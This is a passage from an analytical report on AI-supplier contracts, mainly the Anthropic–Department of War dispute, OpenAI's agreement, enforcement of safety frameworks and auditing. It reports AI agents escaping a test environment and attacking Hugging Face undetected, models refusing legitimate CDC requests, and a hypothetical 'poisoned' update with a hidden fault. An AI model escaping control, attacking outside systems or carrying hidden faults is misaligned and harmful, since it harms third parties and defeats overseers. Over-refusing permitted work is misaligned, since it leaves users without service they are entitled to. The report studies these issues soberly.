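Evidence from public infrastructure is less encouraging. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) used data on more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean, under which private companies ran services such as water, roads and electricity. Later studies used narrower samples. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* covers water and transport, *Opening the Black Box of Contract Renegotiations* covers roads, and slides from the International Transport Forum cover public-private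 partnerships in every sector.

| Sample | Share renegotiated | Time until renegotiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 307 water and transport projects in five countries, 1989–2000 | 53% | 3.5 years on average |
| 61 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru, 1993–2010 | 82% | Under 3 years in every case |
| Partnerships across the region, all sectors | 68% | 1 year on average |
| Partnerships in water only | 87% | 0.8 years on average |

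Many of these contracts were supposed to last for decades. Fifty of the road concessions were changed, more than 540 times in total, or about 11 times each.

Guasch blames both sides for renegotiation. A government may change the rules once a company has built something it cannot move. A company may bid low to win, then insist on better terms when replacing it would be slow and expensive. Badly designed contracts and economic crises also contributed. In the water and transport sample, renegotiation was less likely when a regulator was in place at the time the government awarded the concession, and more likely when the contract capped prices. A hospital comparing bids should likewise be wary of a low price from a vendor that can easily renegotiate it later.

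In the road sample, governments started more renegotiations than companies. Changes that added roads and other works in a government's last year in office cost more than other changes, and governments passed a larger share of their cost to later budgets. This suggests politicians used renegotiation to spend money that voters would notice only after the election.

Public buyers may also renegotiate often because they write rigid contracts. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* finds that they renegotiate more than comparable private buyers, especially where political competition is strong. It argues that a flexible contract lets the parties adapt without formal changes, but that politicians with strong rivals cannot easily tolerate departures from the text. If the hospital group is publicly owned, it should expect to amend its contract formally for changes that a private group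 might settle informally.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A government can also pressure a supplier in ways no private customer can. The best-documented AI example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail.

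American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for them, allowing offensive cyber operations, for instance, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Department used the model or enforce the restrictions technically. The Department nevertheless gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

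That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned the Department's bargaining position into a rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The General Services Administration later proposed something similar for civilian agencies.

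On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He treated Claude as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even in unrelated work. The Department could keep using Claude for up to six months while it switched. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Department's negotiator was still emailing Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "we are very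 close here".

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March:

| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law used for the designation | A provision dating from 2010 on threats to national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim ruling | In March, the district court blocked the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors | On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation |
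| Main ruling | On 27 August, the court ruled for Anthropic on most claims | On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. Together, the rulings let the Department keep Claude out of its own supply chain but rejected the wider bans.

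On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

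### The case for each side

The government's main worry was that a supplier might interfere in a military operation. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. No commander could plan an operation that depended on such a call. Models also refuse some legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

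The Washington majority found this kind of worry reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's reference to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. One judge called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

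The Department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesperson said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. On this view, the restrictions would mainly have given a private company a say over decisions that belong to elected leaders and their appointees.

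Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers. It also showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Department and its cloud providers test each version before using it.

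In the San Francisco case, the government then conceded that remote access was not its real concern and argued instead that Anthropic might one day deliver a "poisoned" update. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why testing each version would be insufficient. Such tests would probably catch a model that refuses too much but might miss a deliberately hidden fault.

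Version pinning and acceptance tests could therefore have reduced several of the Department's worries, but they could not have settled who decides whether a particular use counts as mass surveillance. That was the main issue in the dispute, since the two sides said in public that they opposed much the same things.

### How the Department changed the default

If an ordinary customer and its supplier cannot agree on new terms, the worst outcome is usually that they stop doing business. For Anthropic, that would have meant losing at most $200 million over two years. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, Hegseth threatened the company's business with other customers. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least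 ten times the maximum value of the agreement.

In the hospital example, the equivalent would be the hospital telling the vendor's other customers to stop buying. A contract's default terms cannot protect a supplier if the other side can impose a penalty outside the contract. Anthropic still refused, which shows that even a large threat may not secure agreement when the supplier cares enough about a term or expects to win in court.

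The government depended on Anthropic too. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its powers to keep the technology if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. A contractual right to withdraw may offer a supplier little protection if the government is prepared to do this.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

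Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Altman later admitted that it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The published contract language allows "any lawful use" but refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract ties these references to the rules "as they exist today". Critics doubted that this would make much difference. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and users boycotted ChatGPT.

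Altman had published an amendment by 2 March, three days after the announcement. Under the new wording, nobody may "intentionally" use the system to spy on US persons and nationals at home, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. This shows that a government will sometimes reopen terms quickly when its supplier is under public pressure, at least if the government gives up little.

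Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, sees two weaknesses in the new wording. The word "intentionally" might permit surveillance that results from some other task, such as when an analyst asks the model to map a foreign network and receives profiles of the Americans who contacted it. And "consistent with applicable laws" may mean that the sentence forbids only what the government already interprets the law to forbid.

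OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording to enforce its limits. It supplies the model only through the cloud, where it says it controls access and can run classifiers to check for breaches of its red lines. This could stop a prohibited use before it happens, which a lawsuit cannot do. But the published terms don't specify what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful use. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Department to prefer models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military use, which suggests it would object to such a block.

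### Static and dynamic references to the law

"As they exist today" is a static reference, meaning that the contract uses the law as it stood on a certain date. A dynamic reference follows the law as it changes. A drafter can also combine them and apply whichever version is stricter:

| Change after signing | Static | Dynamic | Stricter of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress permits a kind of surveillance that was illegal | Contract still forbids it | Contract allows it | Contract forbids it |
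| Congress forbids a kind that was legal | Contract allows it, but the new law forbids it anyway | Contract forbids it | Contract forbids it |
| The Department relaxes its own policy on autonomous weapons | Old policy still applies | New policy applies | Old policy applies |
| Government lawyers read an unchanged law more broadly | Unclear | Contract probably allows more | Unclear |

The third row matters most in a defence agreement, because the customer writes the policy. With a dynamic reference, the Department could loosen the supplier's restrictions without asking. A static reference prevents this, but the contract should include a copy of each policy so nobody has to reconstruct the old text years later.

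The problem in the last row is harder to fix. A static reference preserves the words of a law, but the law's effect may depend on court rulings and legal opinions, some of which may be secret. To cover this, the contract would have to state in ordinary language what the parties think the law forbids. It could say, for instance, that the customer will not use the model to combine commercially purchased location data into profiles of Americans. That would be a direct prohibition like Anthropic's, and the reference to the law would add little.

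Tillipman argues that the government is the first to decide whether a given use breaks an agreement, and often the only one to decide at the time. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees must usually keep working and seek money later. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a more flexible deal to which the standard law on contract disputes does not apply. The parties to such a deal have only the dispute procedures they wrote into it.

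The hospital should use a dynamic reference for data protection, because it has to obey new privacy laws whatever its contract requires. It should use a static reference for the vendor's own policies, since the vendor could otherwise rewrite the contract by editing a web page.

### The steps of a renegotiation clause

A renegotiation clause has to answer eight questions: what reopens the terms, how a party gives notice, what each side must disclose, which terms apply during the talks, when the talks end, who decides if they fail, what the default is, and how the parties separate. The hospital's clause might read:

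1. Either party may reopen the price if the Vendor offers a replacement for the Model at a higher price, if the developer announces the Model's retirement, or if a new law makes a term illegal. Nothing else reopens it.
2. The party must give written notice within 30 days of learning of the event and state the change it wants.
3. Within 10 days of the notice, the Vendor will disclose what it charges similar customers and any notices from the developer. The Hospital will disclose its test results.
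4. Existing terms, including the price, continue during the talks.
5. The talks end 45 days after the notice.
6. If the parties have not agreed, each will send a final offer to the expert named in the Schedule, who will choose one of them within 15 days.
7. The Hospital may reject the expert's choice and keep the Model at $3 million a year until the developer retires it.
8. Once the Model retires, either party may leave without a fee. The Vendor will supply its current version for up to six months at the existing price and hand over the Hospital's templates, test cases and corrections.

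The expert must choose one of the two offers and is likely to reject an extreme one, so each side has a reason to be moderate. Under paragraph 4, the old price continues during the talks, so the hospital has a reason to stall when the vendor wants a higher price. Microsoft would similarly have gained from a slow panel under its 2025 agreement with OpenAI. The deadlines in paragraphs 5 and 6 limit the delay to 60 days, the same as the notice the hospital gets before a replacement.

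Paragraphs 7 and 8 favour the hospital. A vendor that has customised its product may hesitate to invest if the customer can leave without paying. Bozzoli and Pommey (2026), in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, study this trade-off for a project owner who learns how attractive leaving is only after the other side has done its work. A modest exit fee that falls over time would give the vendor some security.

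### Which steps fail against a government

| Step | What a government can do |
| --- | --- |
| Reopening event | Create it, by adopting a new policy |
| Notice | Set its own deadline, as with the three days in February 2026 |
| Disclosure | Withhold information as classified |
| Interim terms | Demand continued supply, possibly without the old restrictions |
| End of talks | End them whenever it likes |
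| Neutral decider | Refuse to accept one, or rely on courts to defer on national security |
| Default terms | Add penalties from outside the contract |
| Orderly exit | Leave at will, while making it hard for the supplier to leave |

The failures of the neutral decider and the default terms are the most serious, because the other steps depend on them. A court can still help, as Judge Lin's ruling did, but that ruling took almost six months, and an AI model may be replaced in less time. Another court also reached the opposite result on a parallel designation.

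Some protections are harder for a government to override. A supplier can decide which models to offer before signing, while the customer does not yet depend on the supplier. It can license each use separately, as OpenAI did by requiring a new agreement for intelligence agencies, so that the government has to request additional uses instead of the supplier having to withdraw permission. It can also keep technical control over the model, although a military customer has good reason to resist this.

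A government also needs protection from its supplier. It could ask for a fixed version of the model on its own systems, the right to test every replacement, and 180 days of continued supply under the existing restrictions if talks fail. The two sides could agree on exceptions in writing beforehand, so no one would need to make a call during an operation. Anthropic had already offered to help the Department move to another supplier, so a clause promising an orderly handover would probably have been a small concession.

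## Enforcement by courts, regulators and reputation

A well-drafted term still needs someone who can act when a party breaks it. Who that is depends on the kind of commitment:

| Commitment | Who can act in law | What they can get | How far courts have tested it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer contract or deployment agreement | The other party | Damages, a way out, occasionally an order to perform | Thoroughly for ordinary software, hardly at all for replaced AI models |
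| Safety framework | In California, the Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Apparently no judgment yet |
| Public statement about safety | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | Penalties and court orders | A major case began in November 2026 |
| Statement in a share offering | Investors and the securities regulator | Mainly compensation for losses on the shares | Often for ordinary business claims, not for safety frameworks |
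| White House Accord of 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | There is nothing to test |

### Suing on a contract

If the hospital group's vendor replaces a pinned model without notice, the group can sue for breach. A court will normally award enough money to put the group where it would have been if the vendor had kept the contract, but the group has to prove the amount. Courts seldom order a supplier to keep running a service, so suing is unlikely to restore the old model. Many vendors' standard contracts also cap their liability, often at about a year's fees.

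Agreeing on a sum in advance makes the loss easier to prove. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose was to punish. If the parties had agreed on $50,000 for each unannounced replacement, the group would only have to show that a different model had answered its requests.

A customer can also make a developer's public promise contractually binding by attaching the safety framework, as it stood on the date of signing, to the contract and requiring the developer to follow it. The hospital's vendor is unlikely to agree to be responsible for another company's conduct, but a government or cloud company that deals with the developer directly might get this term. Under Anthropic's RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.

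### Breaking one's own safety framework

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

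The developer in the earlier example saves $10 million a quarter by dropping a safeguard, so a single maximum penalty of $1 million would leave it $9 million ahead. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, a 90-day lapse could cost up to $90 million, but it is unclear how courts will count violations. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which would be $1.8 billion for a company with an annual turnover of $60 billion.

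The most direct challenge under SB 53 so far comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model. In September 2026, the group said that OpenAI had not done so for its latest models and may have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an allegation, not a finding, and the Midas Project cannot take it to court itself. But it is far easier to prove than a claim about whether safeguards were "sufficient", because it depends on whether a specific document exists.

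### California's case against OpenAI

The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI two months later, mainly over a different matter. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover this attack. The law mostly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

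California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

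The state's complaint alleges, in part, that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If a court accepts that such assurances can deceive the public, similar statements in safety frameworks will carry more legal risk. A ruling on nuisance alone would matter much less to drafters, because it would depend on the harm rather than on what OpenAI had promised.

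Privacy policies are an older precedent for treating a company's own policy as enforceable. American companies published them when no general law required it, and the Federal Trade Commission began to treat breaches as deception. The Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of such an order. However, deception law only punishes companies whose conduct does not match their claims, so a company can avoid liability by claiming less.

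### Statements to investors

Safety thresholds now also appear in documents for investors. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share-offering documents, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In a November amendment, the company announced that it had met its automated research threshold. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in its registration statement without showing that it meant to mislead them.

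In a 2017 case about Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, the federal appeals court for the western states treated the code as aspirational and held that investors could not sue over it. Courts would probably treat the reference to a commitment to AI safety and responsibility on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement the same way. Investors could more easily sue over a statement that the company tests every model before release. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), a sincere opinion that turns out wrong is generally not a misstatement, but it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. This could apply to a claim that risk is "low".

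The appeals court also held, in a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, that warning that something might happen can be misleading if it already has. This may help explain why Anthropic replaced its warning about identifying an acceleration too late with an acknowledgement that this had happened.

Investors sue to recover losses on their shares, so they have little to claim if a dangerous lapse never affects the share price. They may also prefer fewer safeguards. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its public purpose too, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how it does so.

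### Promises that enforce themselves

Many promises hold without any legal threat because breaking them would end a valuable relationship. Jonathan Levin worked out how much such a relationship can support in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). In a simple version of his model, a promise holds only if:

gain from breaking it ≤ d ÷ (1 − d) × yearly surplus

The surplus is what the two sides earn together in a year beyond what they would earn apart. A dollar next year is worth d dollars to them today, so if d is 0.9, it is worth 90 cents. Breaking the promise ends the cooperation, and both sides lose the surplus in every later year. If the surplus is $10 million a year, the loss in millions of dollars is 10d for next year, 10d² for the year after and so on, which adds up to 10 × d ÷ (1 − d).

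Suppose a developer has informally promised a cloud company early access to its new models, and a rival cloud company offers $50 million for the same privilege. If d is 0.9, the developer will turn down offers of up to $90 million, so it keeps its word. If d is 0.5, it will turn down offers of only up to $10 million, so it takes the rival's money.

The developer and the cloud company can pay each other, so in Levin's model the limit on what they can credibly promise depends only on their total surplus. If the developer's share is too small to make it keep its promises, the cloud company can promise it a yearly bonus for good conduct. Members of the public cannot pay a developer to keep its safety framework, so the limit on that commitment depends on what the developer itself would lose by breaking it.

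### When a capability jump changes the relationship

If the parties think a much more capable model may end their relationship, they should give the future less weight. With d at 0.9 and a surplus of $10 million, the limit falls quickly as this becomes more likely:

| Yearly chance that the relationship ends | Weight on next year | Largest temptation the promise can withstand |
| --- | --- | --- |
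| None | 0.90 | $90 million |
| 10% | 0.81 | $43 million |
| 30% | 0.63 | $17 million |
| 50% | 0.45 | $8 million |

Expecting the jump weakens the promise today, even if the parties turn out to be wrong about it. If both are sure that the relationship will end in a particular year, cooperation may collapse much sooner. Neither has a reason to keep its word in the last year, so keeping it the year before protects no future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

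A jump can also shift power between partners without ending the partnership. Suppose the partners earn $30 million a year together, while the developer would earn $12 million alone and the cloud company $8 million. The surplus from working together is $10 million. If a new model lets the developer earn $20 million alone, the surplus shrinks to $2 million and the limit falls from $90 million to $18 million. But if the model also doubles their joint earnings to $60 million, the surplus rises to $32 million and the promise becomes stronger than it was before the new model.

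Parties who expect to need each other less should therefore protect their most important terms with more than goodwill. They can put those terms into an enforceable contract, place money with a third party before the jump, or exchange benefits in small steps so that neither has much to gain by walking away. The dates and payment cap that replaced the AGI clause fit this advice, since Microsoft no longer depends on OpenAI's goodwill after a breakthrough. A promise to share the benefits of AI after winning a race is about the hardest kind to enforce through reputation alone, because the winner may no longer need anyone's trust.

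### Combining contracts with trust

*Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms* (2009), Michael Ryall and Rachelle Sampson's study of 52 joint technology development contracts in telecommunications and microelectronics, found that closer relationships went with more detailed contracts, as at Compustar. Firms that made such deals frequently, whether with the same partner or with others, wrote more detailed contracts and were more likely to include penalties.

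Detailed terms may support trust by making it obvious when someone has cheated. But parties that deal often may also write more detailed terms simply because they have more practice and better lawyers. A sample of 52 contracts cannot settle this, and a penalty clause does not show that anyone ever collected the penalty.

Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott looked more closely at how the two work together in *Contracting for Innovation* (2009). Their main examples are agreements between the tractor maker Deere and a supplier of fuel-injection parts, between Apple and a contract manufacturer, and between two drug companies. The parties could not describe the product they wanted, so they committed to a process. Staff from both sides meet regularly, exchange information about progress and problems, and try to agree on the next step. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes up to senior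 managers, who don't like dealing with it. Over time each side learns what the other can do and whether it is honest, which makes the partner hard to replace.

A later article, *Braiding* (2010), argues that courts should enforce such a process lightly. A party that refuses to take part should compensate the other for wasted spending, but not for lost profits on a product that nobody had yet designed. Heavy damages would make people guarded in meetings where they need to speak openly.

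This account is persuasive, but it covers only a few contracts, chosen because they illustrate the idea, and relies mainly on what the parties wrote, so it cannot show how often such collaborations fail. A partner who is expensive to replace is also well placed to demand better terms. The hospital could still copy the process at little cost. Its physicians and the vendor's engineers could review serious errors every month and pass any disagreement that lasts five days to a named executive on each side.

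When something unexpected happens, each party to a contract tends to have a self-serving view of what is fair. In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019), David Frydlinger, a lawyer, and Oliver Hart propose that the parties discuss fairness before signing and write down shared principles, such as honesty, loyalty and equity. Equity means that each side's rewards should be proportional to its contribution and risks. If a new model unexpectedly doubled the physicians' checking time while halving the vendor's costs, this principle would give the hospital a strong claim to a lower price.

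The published cases are encouraging, but advocates of the method selected them and there was no comparison group. *A New Approach to Contracts* (2019), by Frydlinger, Hart and Kate Vitasek, describes a Canadian health authority and its hospital doctors, who used the method after bitter negotiations. It also reports that Dell and FedEx cut the cost of handling returned computers by 42 per cent in two years under such a contract, though the companies changed more than their principles. Hart's earlier work with Moore suggests that a principle as broad as loyalty could raise expectations that the other side then disappoints. The principles probably help most when the parties have worked through concrete examples together, but they are a poor substitute for a notice period or a price.

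### Who checks a developer's promises

Levin's condition assumes that the other side notices a breach. If it notices only one breach in three, a relationship that could withstand a $90 million temptation can withstand only about $30 million. Outsiders rarely see what happens inside an AI company, so better detection may strengthen a safety framework as much as heavier penalties.

When one of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to keep its practice consistent with the description or to report noteworthy departures later. An outside reviewer receives a nearly complete version of the report and comments publicly on its reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved in the review must have no close personal relationships with anyone there.

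The timing weakens this review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the reviewer gets it within a week of when they do. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. By then it may already have acted, although it hopes to complete future reviews before the board stage. The policy also provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

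Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could notice problems earlier. They can watch decisions happen and ask about things that no report mentions. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had begun working with them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written a month earlier, described them as the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development that the company seemed willing to carry out alone. The company can presumably also withdraw their access, so evaluators may hesitate to publish harsh findings unless a contract guarantees a fixed term.

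Employees are often the first to know about a breach. Anthropic's staff can report one anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 gives some staff legal protection if they report serious dangers.

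A reporting channel that ends with managers can fail. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

When outsiders learn of a breach, the damage to a company's reputation matters only if someone treats the company differently as a result. Amodei believes recruits do. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible because leading researchers are scarce. Investors seem less likely to react to a breach. On the day of the New York Times story, OpenAI was reportedly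 seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content, but nobody arranged to check compliance. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in 2024.

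In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

| Measure | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Average of 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

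Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The six highest overall scores went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of action, though the company may still have acted. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Some signatories hardly developed models and had few weights to protect, and Apple had been a signatory for only five months. The scores also don't measure whether companies acted because of the commitments or would have acted anyway. But after more than a year, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their commitments, which is a failure of the commitments even if every company behaved well.

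The scope was also a poor fit for changing models. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, nearly every later flagship model was covered. If it meant the date of release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to test anything. The September signatories closed that gap by measuring each new model against their own best one.

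Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that they have been fulfilled, fit the kind of company that signs them, and require a public report, for example after six months.

### The auditors due under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to have four layers of oversight: internal controls on its frontier models, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure problems are fixed.

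The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws might follow, and Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls |
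| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

This is easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards it will apply.

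Who pays an auditor also affects how truthfully the auditor reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

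The six AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign their auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney against a legal limit, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company monitors its models well enough. The minimum standards due in January would therefore need to set some requirements for things a second auditor can check, such as how many hours of a model's activity the company logged and how quickly someone reviewed each alert.
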